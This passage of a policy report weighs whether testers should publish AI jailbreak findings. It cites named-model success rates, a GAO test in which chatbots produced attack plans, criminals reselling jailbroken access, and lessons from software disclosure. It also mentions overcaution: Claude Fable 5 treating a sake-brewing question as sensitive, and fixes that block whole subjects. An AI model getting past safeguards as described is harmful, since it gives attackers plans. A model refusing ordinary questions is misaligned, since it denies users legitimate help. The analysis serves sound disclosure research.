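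It may not add much even there. Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* described research at Ben-Gurion University in which known techniques still worked on leading models months after being discovered. DeepSeek had a worse record. CAISI publicised the company's weak safeguards in September 2025, but in May 2026 a public jailbreak written for an earlier model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even through the company's own service, where it could have added a filter. A Chinese company may care little about criticism from the US Commerce Department, so this is weaker evidence of how Google would react. American companies can also be slow to learn from each other's failures. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the security firm Mindgard found that a jailbreak that had made ChatGPT produce graphic images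 also worked on Grok.

To separate the effect of publicity from the other causes, testers would need to vary publicity alone. They could find similar weaknesses in 20 models, report them all privately to the developers, and then publish the names and scores of ten models chosen at random. Six months later they would test all 20 again, using new attacks as well as the old ones in case a developer had blocked only the exact prompts it received. New laws and rising capability would affect both groups about equally, so a larger improvement in the named group would be good evidence that publicity works.

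However, there are few leading developers, and they read about each other, which would reduce the difference between the groups. It might be more practical to randomize which of each company's scores are published, for example by publishing its score for explosives and keeping its score for chemical weapons private. Nobody seems to have run either experiment.

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release. The updates will show whether Google and SpaceXAI catch up, but not why. Results from Gray Swan suggest that Google was still behind OpenAI in November 2026. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of jailbreaking the new Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan and FAR.AI used different tests, so comparing their results can't measure Google's progress since July.

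### Choosing a chatbot

Test results that name the chatbots give customers information they could use. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covered a test of ten chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose testers posed as people planning shootings and bombings. On average, the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time. Meta AI did so in 97% of responses and Perplexity in 100%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. A school could use these figures to decide which chatbot to give its pupils. It couldn't use UK AISI's May 2024 findings that way, because Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* could identify the models only as "four undisclosed LLMs".

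It is less clear that customers will act on the information, because jailbreaks mostly harm other people. A hospital that buys Grok for its staff loses nothing directly if a stranger uses Grok to plan a bombing, so it has little selfish reason to pay for better protection. Strong safeguards may even annoy its staff. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is made, the system treated the question as sensitive biology and switched to a less capable model. A leaderboard that counts only jailbreaks would reward that behaviour.

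A newer ranking takes account of this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 to help users and decision-makers choose. The index measures both whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, and whether they answer harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

Public bodies could also make FAR.AI's Minimal Standard a condition of purchase, as the group suggests. A developer that failed it would then lose sales, even if no individual hospital or school had looked at the leaderboard.

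### Checking developers and testers

Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a new model with their previous one. Customers learn that protection has improved but not whether it is effective. OpenAI called GPT-5.5's safeguards its strongest, but outsiders could conclude little from that until they learned how quickly UK AISI had broken them. An independent test can also support a company's claims. Anthropic and OpenAI can now cite FAR.AI's results, which are more convincing than their own assurances.

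Publishing the results exposes the testers to similar checks, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) discovered in November 2026. GAO audits the federal government for Congress. That spring it had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the safeguards on all four initially triggered, but investigators got past them with common techniques. Within 12 hours, each platform had produced a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

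According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that GAO had no control group to show what someone could find with a search engine. GAO had acknowledged that the information was not new, but said that the platforms assembled it into plans in hours instead of weeks or months. It could not measure the time saved without people attempting the same task without the chatbots. Its report is therefore good evidence that the safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence about uplift.

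SpaceXAI added that GAO had used a paid American account, which has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. If so, an anonymous or foreign user might have found the chatbot harder to jailbreak. Readers can weigh these objections because GAO published its approach and the companies' replies. Critics had much less to examine in the three sentences that UK AISI published in February 2024.

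### Informing lawmakers

GAO ran its tests at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress. One of her first hearings will focus on AI risks, Mascaro (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Raw Story reported that she wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards and require companies to report illegal activity to the police.

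This link is clearer than any between publication and developers' spending, but it is modest, because Hassan was already interested enough to commission the tests and hearings often lead to no action. Still, a senator can question company executives about a public finding by Congress's own watchdog more easily than about one from a confidential briefing.

Hassan also did not need to know which platform had produced which plan. Legislators writing a rule that applies to every developer mainly need to know that safeguards fail and that better ones are feasible. GAO's anonymous results are enough to show the first, but showing the second requires a comparison like FAR.AI's, in which some products' safeguards work where others fail.

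### A baseline for researchers

Published measurements also let researchers correct one another. In 2024 UK AISI found that its jailbreaks only slightly reduced the accuracy of models' answers. Researchers at ETH Zurich later reported that jailbreaking could cut accuracy by up to 92%, in a model trained to refuse mathematics questions. This suggested that a jailbroken model might be too confused to be dangerous. More recently, researchers at Anthropic found that the loss of accuracy almost disappears in newer, more capable models. Gleave concluded from these results that nobody should rely on that loss for safety. If all three teams had kept their results private, developers might still be relying on it.

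A baseline is only useful if people know what it measures, and jailbreak tests vary widely. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. For one model, Gemini 3 Pro, the two success rates differed by 55 percentage points.

Rankings can change with the test as much as scores do. In *aiXamine* (2026), an academic comparison, two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored about 99 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, ahead of Claude 4.5 and well ahead of GPT-5. Yet Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. *aiXamine* tested the models as their developers supplied them, with a few standard attacks, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the models would resist someone who has the model files and plenty of time.

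Testers also have to decide how much of the test to release. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so they don't end up in the data used to train new models. This keeps scores comparable from year to year, but outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's account of what it asked.

### Should testers name the models?

Anonymous results don't embarrass any particular company or help buyers choose between products. The usual reply is that anonymity secures the voluntary access UK AISI depends on. If companies stopped cooperating, the public would gain a few embarrassing headlines but lose tests that let developers fix flaws before launch. However, the idea that UK AISI fears this is an inference.

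The little evidence available suggests that naming companies does less harm than this reply implies. After UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 became public, OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-5.6, and OpenAI itself published some unflattering results. The White House, not the companies, interrupted the institute's access in September 2026. But OpenAI has relatively strong safeguards. A company near the bottom of the ranking has more to lose from being named and might be less forgiving.

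It is also unclear from the American experience whether naming models discourages companies from agreeing to tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements after CAISI had begun naming models, but its reports had mostly criticised Chinese products and made American ones look good.

The argument about access applies only to tests that need a developer's permission. FAR.AI and GAO used products that any customer can pay for. Companies can ban a tester's account, and one locked GAO out, but only after its chatbot had produced the plan. A government tester could keep its findings about an unreleased model confidential and still test the finished product under its own name, as CAISI did with the American models it used for comparison.

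GAO did not need the companies' goodwill, but it still withheld which platform produced which plan, to avoid helping attackers. Customers may have lost little. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) noted that GAO had randomly assigned each platform to only one of two scenarios. Since all four failed, the names would not have allowed a fair ranking. But they would have shown customers which company had locked the account and which had done nothing.

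### When every headline says the same thing

Some critics of publication worry less about attackers than about the effect on other readers. If every report shows that chatbots can be jailbroken, readers may stop paying attention or decide that all the products are equally bad. A manager who thinks they are equally bad has no reason to pay more for a well-protected model, which gives developers less reason to build one.

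The first half of this worry lacks good evidence. Reports of this kind had been appearing for years by November 2026, yet GAO's still attracted national coverage and a promise of hearings. The second half is easier to document. The Next Web, reporting on Cisco's tests of 15 models, said that no AI model is fully resistant to questions about biological weapons. That was true, but the attacks' success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. UK AISI's finding that it had broken every system it tested likewise leaves out large differences in how long that took.

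Testers can't control how the press covers their results, but they can choose which number to put first. FAR.AI led with the hundredfold difference in cost between jailbreaking the weakest and strongest models, and much of the discussion that followed was about why some companies had protected their models and others had not.

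## Can publishing the results help people misuse chatbots?

FAR.AI's cost comparison shows that Grok 4.5 is far cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5, which could help an attacker choose a chatbot as easily as it helps a school. The attacker would still have to find a jailbreak, unless the report also included the method. The risk from publication therefore depends mostly on the level of detail. Headline results probably give criminals little help, because they already share jailbreaks and know which chatbots are weak, but a working method for a well-protected model could help them a lot.

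### What an attacker can learn from a report

If a government says only that it found a jailbreak, attackers learn only that one is possible. That helps them somewhat, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. But UK AISI has already announced that it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so attackers would learn little from most such statements. The exception would be a model with a reputation for resisting attack. If a government announced a universal jailbreak of a model for which FAR.AI had found none, some people who had given up might start again.

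Unlike anonymised results, success rates for named models show which model is weakest. This helps people who want forbidden answers and don't care which chatbot supplies them. They can also find out by trying several chatbots, and some evidently have. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. The article appeared in August 2026, three weeks after FAR.AI's leaderboard, but a service with five price tiers probably took longer than that to set up.

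If a report names only the class of technique, a skilled attacker knows where to look, but an unskilled one may learn nothing usable. UK AISI gave slightly more detail than this in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. AI agents may reduce the skill an attacker needs, since *Claudini* (2026) showed that they can build new attacks from the published literature and do much worse without it.

The working method requires almost no skill to use, so one publication can equip thousands of people at once.

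Harmful answers published as proof that a jailbreak worked directly help malicious readers, and testers have less reason to publish them than any other part of the results. If readers doubt that Heron answered 46 of 50 questions about toxic chemicals, the institute can show the answers privately to a few vetted chemists instead of publishing them.

### When does publication favour attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research that people could misuse prevents more misuse than it enables. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI initially held back in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of that decision had borrowed their arguments from software security, where researchers usually publish flaws after warning the vendor. Shevlane and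 Dafoe thought those arguments might not hold for AI.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The most capable attackers could discover it themselves and the least capable can't apply it, so those in between gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the researcher publishes. Ready-made code helps even people with very little skill, while a scientific insight mainly helps people who could almost have reached it themselves. For jailbreaks, publishing a working method is like publishing code, and describing the class of technique is like publishing an insight.

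Defenders also gain from publication only if the information is new to them. How much they gain then depends on whether it brings more people to work on the problem, whether a good solution exists, and whether they can spread that solution easily. Software flaws fit these conditions well because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system one building at a time, so the paper was much more useful to burglars than to locksmiths.

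Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do net harm to security "in a significant fraction of cases" in AI, and more often than in software. But their main reason doesn't apply well to jailbreaks. They were thinking of AI that exploits social habits nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. A developer can change a chatbot on its own servers for every user at once, though finding a fix is often the hard part.

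Open-weight models look more like the master keys, but a published jailbreak adds little for their users, who can already remove the refusal training. The framework suggests the most caution about closed models with strong safeguards, because attackers have few alternatives to a published jailbreak.

The developer is usually the main defender, and a tester can send it the full method privately. Publication can then still add pressure, warn other developers and attract more researchers, but the developer already has the details it needs for a fix. This is a reason to judge publication separately from the private report.

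A tester might still defend publishing by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defense because every researcher could use it to excuse their own contribution. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

### Would attackers find the jailbreak anyway?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people independently rediscover the same jailbreak. Some proposed severity scales include a score for "discoverability", but a person has to estimate it. The nearest evidence is an anecdote from the security company ZeroFox, which reported that on 10 June 2026, one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum claimed to have a jailbreak for it. If true, this shows that attackers can find jailbreaks within a day, but forum users have reason to boast. Two days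 earlier, a Telegram user had claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so the forum user's jailbreak may have been narrow, Anthropic may have fixed it, or it may never have worked.

FAR.AI's random search better shows how much the chance of rediscovery varies between models. An attacker with similar software would soon find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but could search much longer without finding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping a method secret therefore protects people much less if it works on Grok than if it works on Fable 5. However, the search found 63 different combinations that worked on Grok, so two attackers would often find different ones, and a developer that blocked only one would leave the other 62.

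Only one person may need to discover a jailbreak if they share it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreak prompts, to reconstruct how this happened in 2023. Over ten months the site listed 76 distinct jailbreaks that met the study's criteria. A few dominated for a while before others replaced them. The votes reflect which prompts people liked, so the researchers had to simulate how often people used each one.

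### How long do public jailbreaks work?

The best measurements of how long published jailbreaks keep working are old. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested public jailbreak prompts on successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT. The prompts from the major online communities worked about as well on the June 2023 version as on the previous one. On the November version, about 71% of them succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

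The November model also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when they were combined with the old jailbreaks. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. If the safeguard recognised the old prompts by their wording, it might have missed reworded versions.

*JailbreaksOverTime* also found that new jailbreaks resembled old ones, so a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks got worse only slowly over the next nine months. Developers can therefore use published jailbreaks to train classifiers that catch some unpublished ones. However, a published technique can also keep working after the exact prompt in which it first appeared stops working.

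Developers have since improved their defences unevenly, and an old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek in 2026. The security company Bitsight found prompts from 2023 still circulating on criminal forums. This is poor evidence that the prompts work, since they are easy to copy and sellers may know that theirs are useless.

### Do they work on other models?

A jailbreak published for one chatbot is more dangerous if it also works on others. Earlier studies summarised in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found that jailbreaks developed on open-weight models can work on closed ones. An attacker can therefore practise on an open-weight model without being monitored by the closed model's developer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured transfer across 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak was more likely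 to transfer if it was strong against the first model and the two models represented information in similar ways.

But even very similar models have different weak points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 150 small models with the version of OLMo 2 released by Ai2, an American research institute. Judging by a dozen of them, the models were about equally vulnerable overall, with average scores between 0.46 and 0.51 on attacks with harmful requests, but the prompts that worked best varied more. The correlation between each model's weak points and those of the released version averaged 0.64, where 1 would mean the same prompts worked best on both.

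These were tiny models, and a large company's chatbot also has classifiers. Still, the result suggests that an exact prompt may work much less well on a newly trained model, even if that model is no safer. The general technique may stay useful for longer, because an attacker can use it to look for another prompt that works. Withholding the prompts but describing the technique in detail may therefore protect the current model better than later ones.

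### What criminals actually use

Government-backed hackers have tried published jailbreaks, with little success in the cases that Google caught. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described how groups from more than 20 countries used its chatbot Gemini. In a few cases, hackers pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts and added their own request at the end. Gemini refused to help with malware, and after one refusal the hackers abandoned the session. However, Google could count only the misuse it noticed, and a jailbreak that worked well might have been harder to notice.

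Later reports focused more on improvised deception. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, described hackers who invented professional identities and cover stories to get help finding software flaws. A government report on jailbreaks would have been of little use to them because they already had their own approach.

Less skilled criminals can copy jailbreaks from each other. The Russian security company BI.ZONE reports in *Dark AI* that more than 77% of the AI-related posts it examined on underground forums were about getting round the restrictions on public models. Attackers share step-by-step instructions and ready-made prompts, which appeal to people with few technical skills. The number of posts rose sharply in December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributed to the release of several major models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also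 came out that December, but it is a less plausible cause because it named no vulnerable model and contained no jailbreak method.

In the clearest case of a published method becoming a product, the publisher was a criminal rather than a tester. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial with six ways of getting round Claude Opus's safeguards, and another user replied that they worked. By 21 June, Trim was advertising an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, built around jailbroken Claude. The access to Claude had cost $4 from a reseller.

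Trim's success rates are advertising claims, and it is unclear how many people used the tool. But the case shows that someone can package a working method for customers who don't understand it, so a jailbreak may take less skill to use soon after it is published. The tutorial also listed other companies' models to try when Claude refused. It did so four months before FAR.AI published its leaderboard, so criminals were already comparing models on their own.

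Criminals can also buy AI services marketed as making jailbreaks unnecessary. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported on one called Luciferus, which the security company Sophos found could generate malware. Others are less sophisticated than advertised. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) covered a Russian study of a service whose source code had leaked. The service used an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to act as an AI without restrictions and supplied with public articles on security. Of its more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, another supposedly custom-built criminal AI, ran partly on Gemini.

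These services suggest that many criminals still depend on mainstream models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) described a study by Cisco's Talos security group of files that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models to write malware and look for software flaws. These hackers may not be typical, since they were careless with their files. But if criminals could do everything they wanted with open-weight models, they would have less reason to risk a company's monitoring, and a new jailbreak of a closed model would be less useful to them.

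There seems to be no public case of a criminal using a jailbreak method that a government tester published. This is only weak evidence that publishing methods would be safe, because government testers have published hardly any. It does support the narrower view that publishing headline results is low-risk. Criminals had many ways to learn that chatbots are vulnerable, and the reports describe them exchanging prompts, not success rates.

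### A simple model of exposure

Publishing a flaw may help attackers find it sooner, but it may also make the developer fix it sooner. A small calculation shows how these effects trade off. Suppose a tester reports a flaw to the developer today, no attacker knows about it yet, and attackers find it independently at a constant rate *r* per day. The developer fixes it after *T* days. The public is exposed from the day attackers find the flaw until the developer fixes it, or not at all if the fix comes first.

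The chance that attackers have found the flaw by day *t* is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over all the days until the fix gives the expected number of days of exposure:

T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

The figures below are invented. In the first case, the tester tells only the developer, which takes 60 days to fix the flaw. In the second, the tester also publishes a headline result. Attackers then search harder and find the flaw at a rate 50% higher, but the developer is embarrassed into fixing it within 20 days. In the third, the tester publishes the working method at once, so attackers have it from the start, and the developer rushes out a fix in 10 days. The last column shows what happens if the developer doesn't fix the flaw for a year.

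| What the tester does | Discovery rate *r* | Days to fix *T* | Expected days of exposure | Expected days if nothing is fixed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports privately | 0.01 | 60 | 14.9 | About 268 |
| Also publishes a headline result | 0.015 | 20 | 2.7 | About 299 |
| Publishes the working method at once | Immediate | 10 | 10 | 365 |

With these inputs, publishing the headline result leads to by far the least expected exposure if it speeds up the fix. When attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before the fix, expected exposure is roughly rT²/2, where r is the discovery rate and T is the repair time. Raising the discovery rate by half therefore raises exposure by about half, while cutting the repair time to a third reduces exposure to about a ninth. Even if publishing the headline result shortened the repair only from 60 days to 50, expected exposure would be about the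 same as with the private report.

Silence leads to the least exposure if publicity doesn't speed up the fix. The final column shows this for a developer that does nothing, though the headline adds only about 31 days of exposure over the year because attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Silence also leads to less exposure if the developer would have acted quickly without publicity. With a private report and a fix in 20 days, the expected exposure would be only 1.9 days.

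The result therefore depends on how the developer responds to private reports, which testers may not know in advance. Adam Gleave contrasted the responses of two companies. One already treated a private report as urgent, so publicity would add a little risk there and save no time, but it might be the only way to get the other company to act.

The model also counts every day of exposure as equally bad, regardless of uplift or the number of attackers. By this measure, publishing the working method (10 days of exposure) is better than the slow private report (14.9 days). But thousands of people might use the published method during those 10 days, while only one gang might be using the flaw during the 14.9. If the jailbreak gave expert help with a weapon, one day with thousands of users could be worse than a month with one gang.

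The model also assumes that there is one flaw and that the fix works. UK AISI's repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 suggest that similar flaws may remain after a fix. If they do, a quick fix reduces exposure to the reported jailbreak but may reduce exposure to jailbreaks in general by much less.

### Isn't the information already online?

Some people doubt that this matters, because a determined person can find most forbidden answers with a search engine. Google (2023) took a similar view in its rules for paying people who report flaws in its AI products. The rules excluded harmful answers that were already available online and, more generally, any harmful use already possible with other tools. One example was finding flaws in open-source software, which people could already do with publicly available analysis programs.

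The objection is sound for mild content. If a jailbreak only gets a chatbot to swear or to repeat an encyclopedia's account of an explosive, the attacker gains almost nothing, and publishing the method or the output does little harm. Google also had good reason in early 2025 to describe AI as useful to hackers but not yet a "game-changer".

The objection is weaker for expert-level help, which is valuable because it applies information to a particular problem. GAO made this point about its chatbots' attack plans, which were valuable because they saved time. Later evidence has also weakened Google's own example. In May 2026 the company reported that hackers were using AI models as "expert-level force multipliers" to search for software flaws. It had also found criminals with a way of exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and was highly confident that they had developed the method with AI. Conventional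 analysis programs tend to miss this kind of flaw, and nobody could have looked it up because the software's makers did not know about it. Google did not identify the model, so it is unclear whether the criminals needed a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a similar change in attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Individual criminals and a hacktivist attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such campaigns are. The cases also involve hacking, so they are poor evidence of how much a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, which requires laboratory work as well.

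The related objection that the jailbreaks themselves are already online holds for the prompts that CAISI used on DeepSeek, but not for the best-protected model in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which testers could break only with a newly developed jailbreak. Publishing that method would have saved an expert attacker about seven hours, and a novice probably far more.

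## How does software security handle the same problem, and where does the comparison fail?

Software security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish working attack methods. Most now accept coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. This is the obvious model for jailbreaks, but it assumes that a vendor can remove a fault and confirm that it is gone.

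### From secrecy to the 90-day deadline

In the 1980s, people who found a software flaw usually told only the vendor or a small circle of administrators. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding a coordination centre, now known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre passed researchers' reports to vendors and issued public advisories, usually once there was a patch (a repair that users can install).

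Many researchers thought this suited the vendors, who could leave a flaw open for months while outsiders knew nothing. From 1993 some researchers posted flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes before a patch existed and sometimes with exploit code, a working program for attacking the flaw. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, feared that vendors would ignore private reports about flaws criminals already knew, while vendors feared that full disclosure would help people attack flaws they could never have found themselves. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a compromise under which it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after it was reported, with or without a patch.

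*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* later gave an economic reason for such deadlines. In its model, a public-spirited planner sets the deadline and a vendor decides how fast to work. The vendor pays for the patch but suffers only part of the harm from attacks, so without a deadline it takes too long. Instant publication gives it no time to write the patch, so the best policy lies between instant publication and no deadline.

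Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, made 90 days the best-known deadline for fixing a flaw before it is published. Some vendors were angry when the team enforced it. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), the team published flaws in Apple and Microsoft software that the companies had not fixed in time, then added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a patch. In July, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would name the vendor and product about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. This is software's closest equivalent to publishing a headline result about a named chatbot.

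### Does disclosure make vendors work faster?

The main evidence is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, another database of flaws, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public.

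If that daily chance stays constant, the average wait falls by 60%, for example from 60 days to 24. This is close to the invented figures in the earlier exposure model, where a headline result shortened the repair from 60 days to 20. But the publicised flaws weren't chosen at random, and they may have differed from the others in ways the records didn't capture.

Project Zero's own figures also look good. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 reported and fixed since October 2014. The second figure is flattering because it excludes flaws that were still open in February, even if they were reported in October. Project Zero (2019) later said that one vendor had become 40% faster at fixing flaws. Without similar flaws that had no deadline to compare against, these figures can't show how much the deadline contributed.

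Publishing a jailbreak may put less pressure on the developer than publishing a software flaw does. When Project Zero publishes a flaw in Windows, it exposes Microsoft's customers, who will complain to Microsoft, but most of the potential victims of a published jailbreak are not the developer's customers.

### Does it bring more attacks?

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate use, so any traffic reaching them is suspicious. During nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, they looked for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws and found attacks on only 44.

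In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. That figure appears to come from a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two of the periods, but the calculation uses a rise of 1.96. Correcting the error reduces the estimate to roughly 0.25. A regression that followed each flaw over time put the effect at about 0.11. So publication probably increased attacks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

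Attackers also learned from patches, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. When a patch came out with the announcement, the first attack followed after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without one.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average and, for 15 of the flaws, reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

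These numbers support both sides of the old argument over disclosure. Secrecy left a few victims undefended for most of a year, but disclosure then attracted many more attackers. However, attackers already had working exploits for all 18 flaws, so the numbers probably overstate the effect of a researcher publishing a flaw that nobody has used.

Most software flaws never attract many attackers. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi examined 374 flaws that attackers had exploited and found that fewer than 10% of them accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. The jailbreaks on JailbreakChat followed a similar pattern, with a few favourites at any time. There is no good way yet to predict which jailbreaks will become favourites. If there were, testers could safely publish many of the others.

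*The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) studied how well coordinated disclosure protects people by recording attacks on 63 newly published flaws over two years. Disclosure worked 56% of the time, judged by whether events happened in the right order, such as a fix coming before the first attack. But network filters that recognise known attacks would have stopped about 95% of the attack traffic, assuming their owners updated them automatically. This is encouraging for chatbots, because a classifier does much the same job as a network filter and the developer can update it without waiting for anyone else.

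### Deadlines are getting shorter

All these measurements predate AI systems that can find flaws on their own. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers are also faster and can often work out a flaw almost as soon as the patch appears. Silvanovich called the existing timetable "clearly insufficient". Arghire (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that Project Zero will cut its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

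Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other organisations' software, announced shorter disclosure deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From 2027, its 90-day deadline will fall to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explained that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the wait. But Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

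AI may also make it riskier to announce that a flaw exists, even without giving details. When Google's Project Zero began naming affected products early, Willis said this would not help attackers because the team would share no technical details, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. A year later, Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a programmer whose AI agents had found an unpatched flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". The programmer concluded that a rumour might now be enough to find a flaw.

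A rumour of a flaw should help an attacker less with a closed chatbot than with open-source software. An agent can study open-source code in private indefinitely, but to jailbreak a closed model it eventually has to send requests to the developer's servers, where monitoring may catch it. Still, the anecdote is a good reason for testers to be careful about naming the class of technique, since an agent can try hundreds of variations on a hint that a person would find too vague.

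### A jailbreak has no faulty line of code

There is some disagreement about how far software's rules can apply to AI. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, argued for applying them, while the opinion piece *AI security is the new zero-day, and we’re not ready* called for abandoning the idea that processes built for traditional software could secure AI. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) took a position between the two in *Securing AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wanted to keep disclosure but warned readers to expect slower and less complete repairs.

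A typical software flaw is a mistake in a particular place, such as a missing check on password length. Once a programmer corrects it, the attack stops working. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can't trace a flaw to particular numbers. Lohn and Hoffman described a contest to make an image-recognition system resist doctored pictures. The winning entry cut the system's accuracy from 79% to 62%, and doctored pictures still fooled it more than half the time.

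Adjusting a classifier is cheaper than retraining a chatbot, but it can block harmless requests. Suppose Heron, the invented chatbot, receives 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them use a newly reported jailbreak. Northmere tightens a classifier so that it catches 95% of the jailbreaks and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of other requests. Each day, the classifier now stops 950 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

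Software fixes occasionally have side effects like this. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer chips whose fixes slowed the machines down. Such side effects are normal when fixing jailbreaks, and a deadline can make them worse. A developer with 30 days to act may block a whole subject, such as chemistry. The person who reported the jailbreak would then think it was fixed, but a chemistry teacher would find that the chatbot no longer answers ordinary questions about the subject.

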